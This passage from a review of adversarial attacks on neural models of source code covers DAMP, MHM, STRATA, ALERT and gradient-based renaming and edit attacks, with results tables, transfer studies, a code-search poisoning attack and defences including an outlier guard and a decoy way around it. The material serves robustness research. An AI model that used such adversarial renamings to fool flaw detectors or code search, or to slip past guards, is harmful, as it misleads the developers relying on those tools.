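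| Target | Renaming: target name | Renaming: TFIDF | Renaming: DAMP | Unused variable: TFIDF | Unused variable: DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| init | 84.47 | 74.33 | 48.44 | 96.67 | 87.62 |
| mergeFrom | 72.79 | 9.01 | 10.39 | 29.34 | 22.65 |
| size | 99.47 | 77.91 | 78.27 | 98.98 | 95.96 |
| isEmpty | 88.61 | 98.11 | 79.04 | 99.72 | 87.63 |
| clear | 89.56 | 89.00 | 82.80 | 98.55 | 97.89 |
| remove | 84.94 | 84.83 | 63.15 | 99.24 | 80.02 |
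| value | 99.77 | 71.81 | 76.75 | 98.16 | 98.33 |
| load | 86.75 | 85.46 | 55.65 | 97.22 | 86.65 |
| add | 92.88 | 86.72 | 68.60 | 95.29 | 93.75 |
| run | 95.11 | 40.92 | 51.52 | 62.87 | 77.63 |
| Unweighted mean | 89.4 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 87.6 | 82.8 |

The targeted success rate of up to 89% in the paper's summary is for mergeFrom, the easiest of the ten targets. On average, renaming with DAMP produced the target in about 39% of methods, and adding an unused variable did so in about 17%. mergeFrom may have been so easy because many methods with that name come from Google's Protocol Buffers, a tool that generates code with the same variable names repeatedly.

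TFIDF beat DAMP at renaming for four targets, including mergeFrom, where it succeeded 91% of the time. TFIDF uses no gradients, so much of code2vec's weakness must come from simple associations between variable names and method names in the training data. TFIDF's formula is flawed because it gives the highest possible score, 1, to a variable name that occurred only once, in a method with the target name, although the model may have learned very little about that variable name. A better way of counting might have worked more often.

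Using the target name as a variable name made code2vec predict the target in only about 11% of cases, so the model does not simply copy a word from the body into the method name. A variable called `size` may occur in methods with many different names, so it is not necessarily strong evidence that the method is called `size`.

### Making a graph network choose the wrong variable

Yefet and colleagues also attacked two graph networks on a different task, VarMisuse. The model is given a C# program with one use of a variable removed, and it has to choose the missing variable from two to five candidates that would all compile. A successful attack makes the model choose a wrong variable, which would introduce a bug. The data consist of about 220,000 examples from 29 popular projects.

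In one example, the right choice is a field called DestinationType. After DAMP renames a variable in another method from destination to scsqbhj, the model chooses SourceType instead. DAMP never renames the correct variable or the one the attacker wants the model to choose. These networks read names character by character, so DAMP can build new strings instead of choosing from a list.

| Attack | GGNN | GNN-FiLM |
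|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted, random characters | 96.24 | 95.56 |
| Non-targeted, DAMP | 57.99 | 83.55 |
| Targeted, random characters | 97.84 | 96.19 |
| Targeted, DAMP | 69.00 | 87.62 |

The numbers are again percentages of robustness. Both networks were much more robust to DAMP than code2vec, which was only 6% robust to non-targeted renaming. GNN-FiLM was the most robust, even though DAMP took up to ten steps against it, compared with three against GGNN.

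Yefet and colleagues suggest several reasons. Code2vec chooses among about 200,000 names, whereas the graph networks have at most five options. Code2vec is also shallower and has about 350 million learned numbers, compared with 1.6 million for GGNN and 11.5 million for GNN-FiLM. The two graph networks may differ from each other because GNN-FiLM uses the nodes at both ends of an edge when it passes information along, while GGNN uses only the node at the start. GNN-FiLM may therefore depend more on the program's structure and less on names.

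The experiment can't separate these reasons, because the task, the programming language and the model all changed together. The attack was also weaker in one respect, since it could only rename an unrelated variable. The type of model probably explains part of the difference. When Rabin and colleagues compared models on the same naming task, their graph network kept more of its correct predictions after one renaming than code2vec did. But they did not search for damaging names, so their result doesn't show how well a graph network that predicts method names would withstand DAMP.

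### Other ways to search

An attacker without access to gradients can query the model repeatedly or use statistics about the training data. *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses queries to guide a method called MHM. *STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2021) chooses names from word frequencies or from the length of the model's embeddings. *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) assumes full access to the model and uses gradients to choose both the edit and where in the program to make it.

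| Search | What the attacker needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| DAMP | Gradients | A few seconds at most per method |
| MHM | The probability of the right answer for each version tried | Several hours for the experiments |
| STRATA | Word counts from training data, or the model's embedding table | Under five minutes of preparation, then seconds for 20,000 methods |
| Place and edit together | Gradients | Three to ten rounds of updates per program |

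**MHM.** This search adapts Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard way of drawing samples from a complicated distribution. It picks a variable or function in the program at random, picks a new name at random, and runs the model on the renamed version. Let *q* be the probability of the right answer before the renaming and *q′* the probability after it. MHM keeps the new name with probability

$$\alpha = \min\!\left(1, \frac{1-q'}{1-q}\right)$$

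If a renaming lowers the probability of the right answer from 90% to 70%, the ratio is 0.3/0.1 = 3, so MHM always keeps the new name. If the probability rises to 95%, the ratio is 0.5, and MHM keeps the new name half the time. Accepting some bad moves helps the search avoid getting stuck with a set of names that no single renaming can improve. Unlike DAMP, MHM can change many names in the same program.

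Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on models that identify which of 104 programming problems a C or C++ program solves. A recurrent network was right 92.9% of the time, and ASTNN, which uses the syntax tree, was right 98.2%. They then picked 1,000 programs at random from those that each model classified correctly. MHM fooled the recurrent network on 71.3% of them and ASTNN on 92.1%, so the more accurate model was easier to attack.

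In one program, MHM changed the name sushu, the romanized Chinese word for "prime number", to maxindex. Programmers solving problems about primes tend to use sushu, so the name is useful evidence in ordinary programs and an easy target for an attack. MHM could attack any model that outputs probabilities, but its success rates may not hold for naming models.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a genetic search designed for English sentences. It changed the recurrent network's answer for 92.5% of programs, but only 11.1% of those changes left valid code, so its success rate counting only valid programs was 10.3%. All the programs MHM produced compiled and gave the same results as the originals on the test cases.

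More recent black-box attacks try to find names that mislead the model with fewer queries, or make other edits as well. Duan, Lin and colleagues argue in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) that attacks limited to renaming produce very similar examples and explore too few possibilities. Their tool, Strike, asks a large language model to insert dead code, replace loops or conditions with equivalent ones, and reorder independent statements. It then renames variables in the most damaging version. Strike had a higher success rate than four earlier attacks on three tasks: finding duplicated code, detecting security flaws and summarising code. Duan and colleagues do not claim that every edited program behaves like the original, and they could check this by running programs for only one of the tasks.

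**STRATA.** Springer and colleagues noticed that code2seq's token embeddings usually get longer as tokens become more frequent in the training data, but that the most common tokens have short embeddings again. They suggest that the model learns little about rare tokens, and that the most common ones carry little information about any particular method. Tokens in between have the longest embeddings and might therefore influence the prediction most.

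Code2seq represents an identifier by adding up the embeddings of its first five subtokens. An attacker can exploit this with a name such as windWindWindWindWind, whose embedding is five times as long as the one for wind. If five different subtokens have embeddings of equal length that point in unrelated directions, their sum is only about √5, or 2.2, times as long as each embedding.

STRATA picks one local variable at random and gives it a name built in one of these ways. It does not check the model's answer or try again. The table shows the subtoken F1 after the attack for code2seq trained on Java-Large, which scored 60.8 before it.

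| Tokens chosen from | One token | Five different tokens | One token five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 53.6 | 54.7 | 48.8 |
| 6,000 with the longest embeddings | 54.2 | 39.6 | 36.0 |
| 10,000 most frequent | 54.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |

When the name had one token, choosing from the tokens with the longest embeddings or from the most frequent tokens was no better than choosing from the whole vocabulary. The choice mattered much more when the name had five tokens. Frequency was almost as useful as embedding length, so an attacker can do nearly as much harm without access to the model. These results may slightly overstate the attack's effectiveness, because Springer and colleagues chose the cut-offs of 6,000 and 10,000 by looking for the lowest scores on the test data.

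In a comparison on a smaller model, STRATA lowered F1 by about 26% when it used embedding length and 23% when it used frequency. The gradient-based renaming in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* lowered the score of a similar model by 6%, and it took several hours on the same machine that ran STRATA in seconds. When the gradient-based attack could choose the most damaging of several types of rewrite, it was stronger than STRATA.

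STRATA also supports a loose kind of targeted attack, which succeeds if the chosen word appears anywhere in the predicted name. On the Java-Large model, repeating a token that has an embedding with a large norm five times put that token into the prediction in 37.1% of cases. The success rate was 44.7% for "wind" but only 16.4% for "ixor". DAMP's average of 39% is not directly comparable, because its attack must produce a complete method name, which is harder.

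Ordinary names can fool code2seq too, not just names that would look strange to a programmer, like windWindWindWindWind. In an example from Springer and colleagues, the model correctly predicts sum for a method that adds up a list, but predicts getInt after they rename the variable total to answer.

Springer and colleagues found the same relationship between frequency and embedding length in a recurrent network, but choosing tokens by embedding length, as STRATA does, did not strengthen the attack on it. They suspect that code2seq is vulnerable because it adds embeddings together.

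### Choosing the place as well as the edit

DAMP renames one variable, but another variable in the same method may be easier to exploit. Srikant and colleagues therefore search for the best edit and the best site, a place where an edit is possible, together. The attacker can rename variables, parameters and fields, replace true or false with an equivalent comparison, or add a print statement or dead code.

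Suppose a program has *n* sites and the attacker may edit at most *k*. The variable $z_i$ is 1 if the attacker edits site *i* and 0 otherwise. A one-hot vector $u_i$ holds the new token for that site. With *P* as the original program, the edited program is

$$P' = (1-z)\cdot P + z\cdot u, \qquad \sum_i z_i \le k$$

Each site keeps its original token if $z_i$ is 0 and takes the new one if $z_i$ is 1. Trying every combination would take too long, so Srikant and colleagues temporarily let the entries of *z* and *u* take any value between 0 and 1. They use gradients to improve these values, then sample an actual program using the values as probabilities.

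Alternating between updates to *z* and *u* takes twice as much work per round as updating both at the same time, but it needed only three rounds to reach its best result without smoothing, compared with nearly ten for the joint updates.

They also found that the loss changed very unevenly as the edits changed, which makes gradients less reliable. To smooth it, they average the loss over ten slightly different versions of *u*. In one example, a Python function named `__call__` takes a parameter called `a`. Without smoothing, the best new name the search finds for this parameter is `copies`, which has no effect on the prediction. With smoothing, the search finds `datetime`, which changes the prediction from `call` to `create`.

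The attacked model reads code as a sequence of tokens and writes the function's name one subtoken at a time. Srikant and colleagues tested it on 2,800 Python functions and 2,300 Java methods whose names it had predicted without error. The table gives the percentage of correct subtokens that became wrong.

| Search | Python, 1 site | Python, 5 sites | Java, 1 site | Java, 5 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
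| Random sites and edits | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random sites, edits chosen by gradient | 19.87 | 37.50 | 22.93 | 33.16 |
| Sites and edits chosen in turn | 23.16 | 43.53 | 25.95 | 33.41 |
| The same with smoothing | 30.25 | 51.68 | 29.08 | 40.53 |

Choosing the sites helped less than smoothing did. With one site in Python, choosing the site raised the success rate by 3.3 points, and smoothing added another 7.1. With five sites in Java, choosing the sites added 0.3 points and smoothing added 7.1. The paper's headline improvement of 52% is for one site in Python. In Java, the full method improved on random sites by 27% with one site and 22% with five.

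Editing more sites makes the attack stronger, but with diminishing returns. In Python, the full method made about half of the correct subtokens wrong when it edited five sites and about 60% when it edited twenty.

The zeros for random edits are surprising. Random names often made code2vec mispredict in the DAMP experiments, and random log messages lowered code2seq's F1 in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*. This model is different, and DAMP's random baseline had several attempts per method, but leaving every subtoken unchanged after random edits to thousands of programs would still be unusual. Comparing the gradient-based searches with one another is safer than concluding that random edits never affect this model.

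### Whether an attack works on other models

DAMP needs gradients, which many attackers will not have. Yefet and colleagues say this is not a serious obstacle, because an attacker can query a model many times, train an imitation on its answers, and attack the imitation. This works only if examples that fool the imitation also fool the original. But when they tried attacks found on one of their graph networks against another trained on the same data, they saw no significant evidence of transfer. An imitation with the same design as the original might work better.

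Other studies found that attacks do transfer between models. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) tested a renaming attack called ACCENT on five models that write comments for code. The researchers tried the adversarial examples they found for each model on the other four. They report that performance fell by 50% on Java and 37% on Python for every model except Rencos, which also looks up similar code.

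STRATA's names transfer well between versions of code2seq trained on different collections of Java, because the collections share many of the same words. Names chosen from the Java-Large model's own embeddings lowered its F1 to 35.8. When Springer and colleagues chose them from a model trained on a separate, much smaller collection, F1 fell almost as far, to 37.3. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which Java projects the model was trained on.

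These results may differ because a string like scsqbhj probably exploits one network's learned weights, which other networks don't share. Names such as introsorter work through associations in public code, which any model trained on similar code could learn. No experiment here compares the two kinds of name on the same models, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

Attackers could use transfer against code search engines. Yefet and colleagues suggested that a developer might edit a library so that a neural search engine ranks it too highly. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) develops such an attack. The attacker uses the gradients of a substitute model to make harmful or irrelevant code look similar to a chosen query, without changing the structure of the code's syntax tree. Once the real search engine has indexed the code, it may appear near the top of the results for that query.

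## Language models as name predictors

Code2vec and code2seq learned only to name methods. A programmer can also ask a language model for a name. Such a model is a transformer pre-trained to predict hidden or upcoming tokens in a huge amount of text and code. CodeBERT, from 2020, still needs further training on examples of each task. A large language model such as GPT-4o, from 2024, needs only an instruction to suggest a name for a given method.

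### Smaller tokens and freely composed names

Code2vec replaces any word missing from its table with UNK. Most pre-trained models avoid this with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens, and rare ones stay in pieces. For example, CodeBERT can split the variable name index2dict into index, 2 and dict, and use what it learned about dict from other names. The names newArray and oldArray, which have unrelated entries in code2vec, can share a token.

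The model can build almost any identifier from short fragments, so almost no names are unknown. A meaningless string such as scsqbhj also reaches the model as a series of fragments, which may still affect the prediction.

A language model composes its answer from the same small tokens. If the name *y* consists of tokens *y₁* to *yₘ*, its probability for the input *x* is

$$q(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} q(y_k \mid y_1 \dots y_{k-1}, x)$$

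The model can therefore produce a name that never occurred in training, such as findUserInfoByUserIdAndKey. Code2seq could do this too, but it learned from much less text. The language model's probabilities aren't comparable with code2vec's, because they shrink as names get longer. A name of five tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of 59%.

Language models also use more context than code2vec, which receives at most 200 path-contexts from one method and no comments. CodeBERT takes up to 512 tokens in order, and large models can take whole files. The class name, neighbouring methods and the wording of an error message can then all help the model predict the name. But if another method in the file calls the one whose name is hidden, the model can copy it from the call, so a fair test must hide every occurrence of the name.

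An attacker can also change a program's comments without affecting what the program does. Li and colleagues tested transformers on completing, summarising and searching for code, and found that the most harmful edits were renaming identifiers and inserting or deleting material. The insertions and deletions included adding irrelevant comments and removing real ones, but also involved junk code and unused imports, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of comments. In one example, a transformer summarises a Java method called createTypesTableNames as "create the table names for the given table". When the variables are renamed to var_1, var_2 and so on, the summary changes to "create the types of the types", although the method keeps its name. Transformers that also received the syntax tree were more robust to most of the edits.

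Pre-training still encourages a model to rely on identifiers. In readable public code, a variable called total nearly always holds a total, so using the name helps the model predict the surrounding tokens. Public code also includes minified and badly named programs, so the model trains on some uninformative names, but deliberately misleading names are rare.

### How well language models name ordinary methods

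Liu and colleagues asked five language models to name 50 Java and 50 Python methods from CodeSearchNet, a collection of public GitHub code. Six experienced developers then rated the generated names from 1 to 5, with the methods' original names mixed in at random. The table gives the average rating, the subtoken F1 and the percentage of names that exactly matched the original.

| Source of the name | Java: rating | Java: F1 | Java: exact | Python: rating | Python: F1 | Python: exact |
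|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 3.53 | – | – | 3.25 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.37 | 40.6 | 2 | 4.13 | 28.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4.20 | 51.8 | 22 | 4.03 | 43.8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 4.07 | 44.6 | 6 | 3.80 | 31.9 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.70 | 38.1 | 2 | 3.70 | 34.2 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 4.18 | 38.9 | 4 | 3.82 | 32.7 | 0 |

The developers preferred every model's names to the programmers' names. GPT-4o-mini had the highest ratings in both languages but the lowest F1 in Python. Within each model's answers, the rank correlation between F1 and the human ratings ranged only from −0.03 to 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

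The ratings may overstate the quality of the models' names because the developers saw each method alone. A short name like get can be vague in isolation but clear inside a class called UserCache. The results show that the models write descriptive names, but not that each name would suit its project.

Liu and colleagues also tried naming in two steps, with 200 methods per language. The model first wrote a one-sentence summary of the method, then chose a name from the summary without seeing the code. Language models rated the names. In Java, Qwen2.5's average rating rose from 3.30 to 3.62 and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 4.02 to 3.94. The ratings of the other three models rose in both languages. Any mistake in the summary carries over to the name, so experiments on summarising code are also informative about naming.

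Language models have more difficulty with scientific code. Larsen, Wong and Peruma (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Analyzing and Improving Method Names*, had four language models analyse the grammar of 496 method names from Python notebooks and suggest improvements. The models generally followed good practice, such as starting a name with a verb, but they handled specialised terms inconsistently and agreed only moderately with human annotators. Larsen and colleagues conclude that people need to check the suggestions.

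Neither study edits the code to mislead the models. The study by Liu and colleagues appeared in July 2026, but GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 date from 2024. None of the experiments described here tests the leading models of late 2026 on naming.

### Attacks with names that fit the code

In its original form, DAMP requires each variable name to have one entry in the model's table, so it does not work on CodeBERT, which splits a name into several tokens. The names it finds can also look odd to a programmer. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang et al., 2022) presents ALERT, a black-box attack that searches for plausible replacement names.

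ALERT first hides each token of a variable name and has a pre-trained model suggest tokens that would fit the gap. It assembles these into new names and keeps the 30 whose embeddings, in the context of the program, are most similar to the original's. It then decides which variable to rename first by measuring how much each one contributes to the right answer *y*:

$$I_v = \sum_{i \in \text{pos}(v)} \big(q(y \mid x) - q(y \mid x_{-i})\big)$$

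Here pos(*v*) is the set of places where the variable *v* occurs, and *x₋ᵢ* is the program with the token at place *i* replaced by UNK. Suppose a variable occurs three times and the right answer has a probability of 0.90. If hiding the three occurrences one at a time lowers it to 0.85, 0.70 and 0.88, the variable's importance is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.27.

ALERT tries new names for the most important variable, keeps the one that worsens the model's prediction most, and moves on to the next variable if the prediction is still correct. If this fails, a genetic algorithm combines renamings from different attempts and changes some of them at random.

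Yang and colleagues tested ALERT on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a 2021 model that also learns how data flow between variables. They compared ALERT with a version of MHM restricted to the same plausible names. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each attack changed to wrong ones.

| Task | CodeBERT: MHM | CodeBERT: ALERT | GraphCodeBERT: MHM | GraphCodeBERT: ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
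| Detect security flaws | 35.7 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 77.0 |
| Detect duplicated code | 20.1 | 27.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Identify the programmer | 19.3 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 61.5 |

None of these tasks involves predicting names. Both models were right only 64% of the time when judging whether code had a flaw, a yes-or-no question, so many of their correct answers may have been easy to overturn. When the task is to identify the programmer, variable names are evidence of who wrote the code, so a different answer after renaming is not clearly a fault. GraphCodeBERT was harder to fool than CodeBERT only when detecting duplicated code, so the data flow information it uses is evidently not enough by itself to make a model robust to renaming.

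Yang and colleagues showed four experienced programmers 100 short pieces of C code and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that each new name looked natural and preserved the original meaning. ALERT's names averaged close to 4, while names from the original MHM, which ignores naturalness, averaged 1.86. An attack can therefore succeed often without making the code look suspicious.

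*Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later compared many ways of building such attacks, using CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, a pre-trained model from 2021. It added a fourth task, identifying which of 250 contest problems a Java program solves. In one example, renaming the variable `count` to `nil` makes the model choose the wrong problem.

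They replaced names with random strings, names chosen by ALERT's method of comparing name embeddings, or names chosen by comparing embeddings of the whole program before and after renaming. With a genetic algorithm as the search method, the average success rate was 53.2% for random strings, 49.3% for ALERT's method and 53.5% for whole-program similarity. Random strings thus worked about as well as carefully chosen names. But in a small sample, three developers marked 97% to 100% of the programs with random strings as unnatural, compared with 6% to 10% for ALERT's method and 21% to 35% for whole-program similarity.

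The best combination of methods, which used whole-program similarity and searched with both a genetic algorithm and RNNS, raised the average success rate to 61.4%. RNNS tries a prepared set of names on each variable to find which variables matter most. ALERT scored 47.8% in its original form and 53.4% with the same source of names as the best combination. Detecting duplicated code was again the hardest task to attack, with success rates below 21% when averaged over the three models.

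Wen and colleagues also tried the successful examples on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. An average of 42% still worked for the most effective attack. This test covered only programmer identification, with ten programs per attack and source model. The sample prompt shows GPT-3.5 the original code and the renamed version and asks whether one author wrote both. Answering "no" because the names differ may be reasonable, so the result does not show that 42% of such attacks would make GPT-3.5 misname a method.

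### Summarising code without its names

*How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023) reports an early, informal test of ChatGPT on renamed code. ChatGPT correctly explained several solutions to programming puzzles, but it could not usefully review them after the researchers renamed the variables and functions and added dummy code. Because they made both changes together, the test does not show how much of the failure was due to the renaming.

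*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) changed only the names in code. It tested GPT-4o from 2024 and three models from 2025 on two Python collections. ClassEval contains whole classes, such as a Minesweeper game, with descriptive names. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to contest problems, and its median variable name is about two characters long, compared with about eight in ClassEval.

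GPT-4o scored each summary against a reference, and Le and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores before and after they replaced the names.

| Code to summarise | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, whole class | 87.3 → 58.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 |
| ClassEval, single method | 65.9 → 44.6 | 56.0 → 48.1 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 |
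| LiveCodeBench | 73.4 → 70.1 | 77.5 → 78.2 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |

The average drop was 18.6 points for whole classes, 10.0 for single methods and 3.4 for contest solutions. When the code for a Minesweeper game kept its original names, GPT-4o identified the game and described how to win it. When the names were removed, it described grid updates line by line and never mentioned the game. A contest solution that turns a string into a palindrome got essentially the same summary with or without names, because the operations alone show what it does.

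The scores for single methods come from the task closest to naming, but they probably exaggerate how much renaming variables would harm a naming model. Le and colleagues replaced method names as well as variable names, so the summarising model lost the method's own name, which a naming model is never given. The original summary may also no longer be a fair standard, since a person who saw only a grid of numbers and some counting might not think of Minesweeper either.

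### Predicting what code outputs

Predicting a program's output avoids this difficulty, since the right answer does not depend on the names. Le and colleagues gave the models code and asked what it would output, using 37 complex samples from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. They replaced the names in four ways:

- **Placeholders:** names such as class1, method1 and var1.
- **Lookalikes:** long strings of characters that are hard to tell apart.
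- **Another field:** unrelated terms, such as the names of hormones.
- **False names:** names that suggest the wrong behaviour, such as compute_max for a function that adds numbers.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt, averaged over five runs.

| Collection and model | Original | Placeholders | Lookalikes | Another field | False names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
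| ClassEval, GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| ClassEval, Qwen3-Coder | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| ClassEval, DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| ClassEval, Llama 4 | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
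| LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Accuracy fell in 31 of the 32 comparisons, although some differences are tiny. In ClassEval, each sample accounts for 2.7 points, so a drop of a few points may come from one or two programs. Le and colleagues conclude that performance on this task stays largely unchanged, which understates drops as large as 24 points.

False names lowered accuracy the least on average, by 3.6 points, and lookalikes lowered it the most, by 11.7. If the models had relied mainly on the meaning of names, false names should have done more harm than lookalikes. Lookalikes make it harder to keep track of which variable is which, even for a reader who ignores what the names mean, so some of the lost accuracy may come from mixing up variables.

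False names were the least harmful on ClassEval, but this may not hold for naming. The ClassEval prompt told the models to work through the program step by step, so they could calculate the answer and ignore a word like max. A request for a name doesn't force them to do this, so a false name is more likely to influence the answer.

### When the model remembers the code

A language model may have seen the method it has to name during training. Given a method from a famous library with the name removed, it may recall the original name. A correct answer would then be little evidence of how the model names new code. *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which between 43% and 57% of the outputs from two versions of CodeParrot, a model that generates code, contained memorised information.

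Le and colleagues tested for memorization by changing the programs' inputs. They used GPT-4o to generate new inputs that changed the correct outputs. If a model still gave the output from the original collection, it had probably memorized it. They excluded programs with few possible outputs, such as true and false, because a match could easily be a coincidence.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 programs with their original names, 5 with lookalike names and 2 with false names. The figures for Llama 4 were 9, 5 and 3. This suggests that familiar names help a model recall an answer it has seen. But DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, and lookalike names still lowered its accuracy there by 7.5 points, so memory probably doesn't fully explain the drops in accuracy.

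Researchers can test how a model names methods by changing what a method does while keeping its identifiers. If the model still predicts the old name, it has either reproduced a memorized name or relied on the identifiers, without taking enough account of the new operation. Changing the method's inputs would not test this, because a method has the same name whatever its input.

Nguyen and colleagues used this idea in EMPICA, a set of tests for naming methods, summarising code and predicting output. They tested GPT-3.5, Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and MagicCoder with eight kinds of edit, some of which preserved behaviour while others changed it. Their measure of robustness is the average similarity between the model's answers before and after a behaviour-preserving edit:

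$$\text{Robustness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sim}(o_i, o_i')$$

Here *oᵢ* is the answer for the original code and *oᵢ′* is the answer for the edited code. This robustness measure differs from the percentage used for DAMP. For edits that change behaviour, Nguyen and colleagues measure sensitivity, which is how different the two answers are. A good model should score high on both measures.

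The results varied with the task and the edit, but the models were generally better at keeping their answers when behaviour stayed the same than at changing them when it didn't. In one example, a method called belowZero adds up bank transactions and returns true if the balance ever becomes negative. Microsoft's phi-2 summarised it correctly. Nguyen and colleagues then removed the check for a negative balance, so that the method returned true after the first transaction, whatever its size. phi-2 still summarised the method as returning true if the sum was below zero. An analysis identified belowZero as one of the tokens that influenced this summary. A naming task would hide the method's name, but a variable called negativeBalance could have a similar effect.

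Each model in EMPICA had to analyse code it had generated itself, so unfamiliarity with the code is unlikely to explain its mistakes. But this also makes the test easier than naming code from an unfamiliar company.

The exact matches in the study by Liu and colleagues are weak evidence about whether models recall names from training. The methods came from public GitHub projects, which the models may well have seen in training. GPT-4o-mini reproduced the programmer's name for only one of the 50 Java methods, so it apparently either recalled few names or produced better ones instead. DeepSeek-Reasoner reproduced 11, but it may have been better at guessing programmers' names without recalling them.

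Renaming the variables in a famous method would not establish whether a model names it from memory. If the model then fails, the edit may have removed useful evidence, the new names may have misled the model, or the model may have failed to match the text to what it memorised. A better test would make the same edits to famous methods and to comparable methods written after the model's training ended. A much larger drop in accuracy on the famous methods would suggest memorisation. None of the studies described here has run this test for naming.

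## Defences and what they cost

A defence should make a model harder to mislead without making it much worse on ordinary code. Researchers built the defences described here between 2019 and 2021 for code2vec, code2seq and similar networks, not for large language models. The defences that take the least work leave the trained model unchanged and edit each method before it reaches the model.

### Guards in front of a trained model

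*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, the paper that introduced the DAMP attack, also tests two defences of this kind. One replaces every variable name with UNK. Renaming variables then cannot change the prediction, because the names never reach the model. But code2vec learned to rely on variable names, so it also loses much of the evidence it uses to predict the names of ordinary methods.

The other guard, outlier detection, hides at most one variable. The names in a method usually have something to do with one another, whereas a name found by an attack may have little connection with the rest. For each variable *z*, the guard measures how far its embedding lies from the mean of the others:

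$$d(z) = \left\lVert e_z - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S,\ s \neq z} e_s \right\rVert_2$$

Here *S* is the set of all identifiers and literal values in the method. The formula leaves *z* out of the sum but divides by the full size of *S*, so the result is slightly smaller than the true mean. The guard picks the variable with the largest distance and replaces it with UNK if that distance exceeds a threshold *σ*.

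For example, suppose a sorting method contains five symbols, and each embedding has only two numbers: array (1, 0), i (0.4, 0.1), temp (0.2, 0.1), swapped (0.6, −0.2) and length (0.8, 0). Without array, the embeddings add up to (2, 0), and dividing by 5 gives (0.4, 0). The distance for array is therefore 0.6, the largest of any variable in the method. If an attacker renames array to ttypes, with the embedding (−1, 2), the distance becomes

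$$\sqrt{1.4^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.44$$

With a threshold of 2, the guard leaves the original method unchanged and hides `ttypes` in the edited one. This removes the misleading name from the model's input but doesn't restore the word `array`.

A lower threshold stops more attacks but also hides more harmless names. Yefet and colleagues chose 2.7 because it gave about 75% robustness with a 2% loss of F1 on their tuning data. The test results were similar, with robustness to non-targeted renaming rising from 6.0% to 74.35%.

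The guard was less consistent against targeted attacks. Averaged over the ten target names, renaming produced the attacker's chosen name in 39% of methods without the guard and 10% with it. The success rate fell from 90% to almost zero for mergeFrom, but only from 44% to 40% for load, possibly because the names that suggest load have embeddings close to those of ordinary names.

### An attacker who knows about the guard

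In these tests, the attacker could use the model's gradients but did not know about the guard. An attacker who knew about it could restrict the search to names that pass it. DAMP already ranks the whole vocabulary, so it would only need to calculate the distance for each promising name and skip those above the threshold. The remaining names might be less effective, but the guard would not hide them.

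A decoy could also work, because the guard hides only one variable. Suppose the attacker renames array to ttypes and adds an unused variable with the embedding (4, −3). The distance is now 5.1 for the unused variable and 3.2 for ttypes, so the guard hides the unused variable and leaves ttypes visible. Repeating the check until no distance exceeds the threshold would stop this attack, but not an attacker who chooses names that pass the check.

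Yefet and colleagues did not test either strategy. The 74.35% therefore measures protection against attackers who treat the model as undefended, and could be much too high for attackers who know about outlier detection.

### Retraining the model

Hiding variable names does less harm if the model has learned to work without them. Yefet and colleagues therefore also trained code2vec from scratch with every variable name replaced by UNK, and made the same replacement when testing it.

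Adversarial training keeps the names but teaches the model to resist misleading ones. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on methods as programmers wrote them. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst version of each method that an attacker could produce:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} J(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

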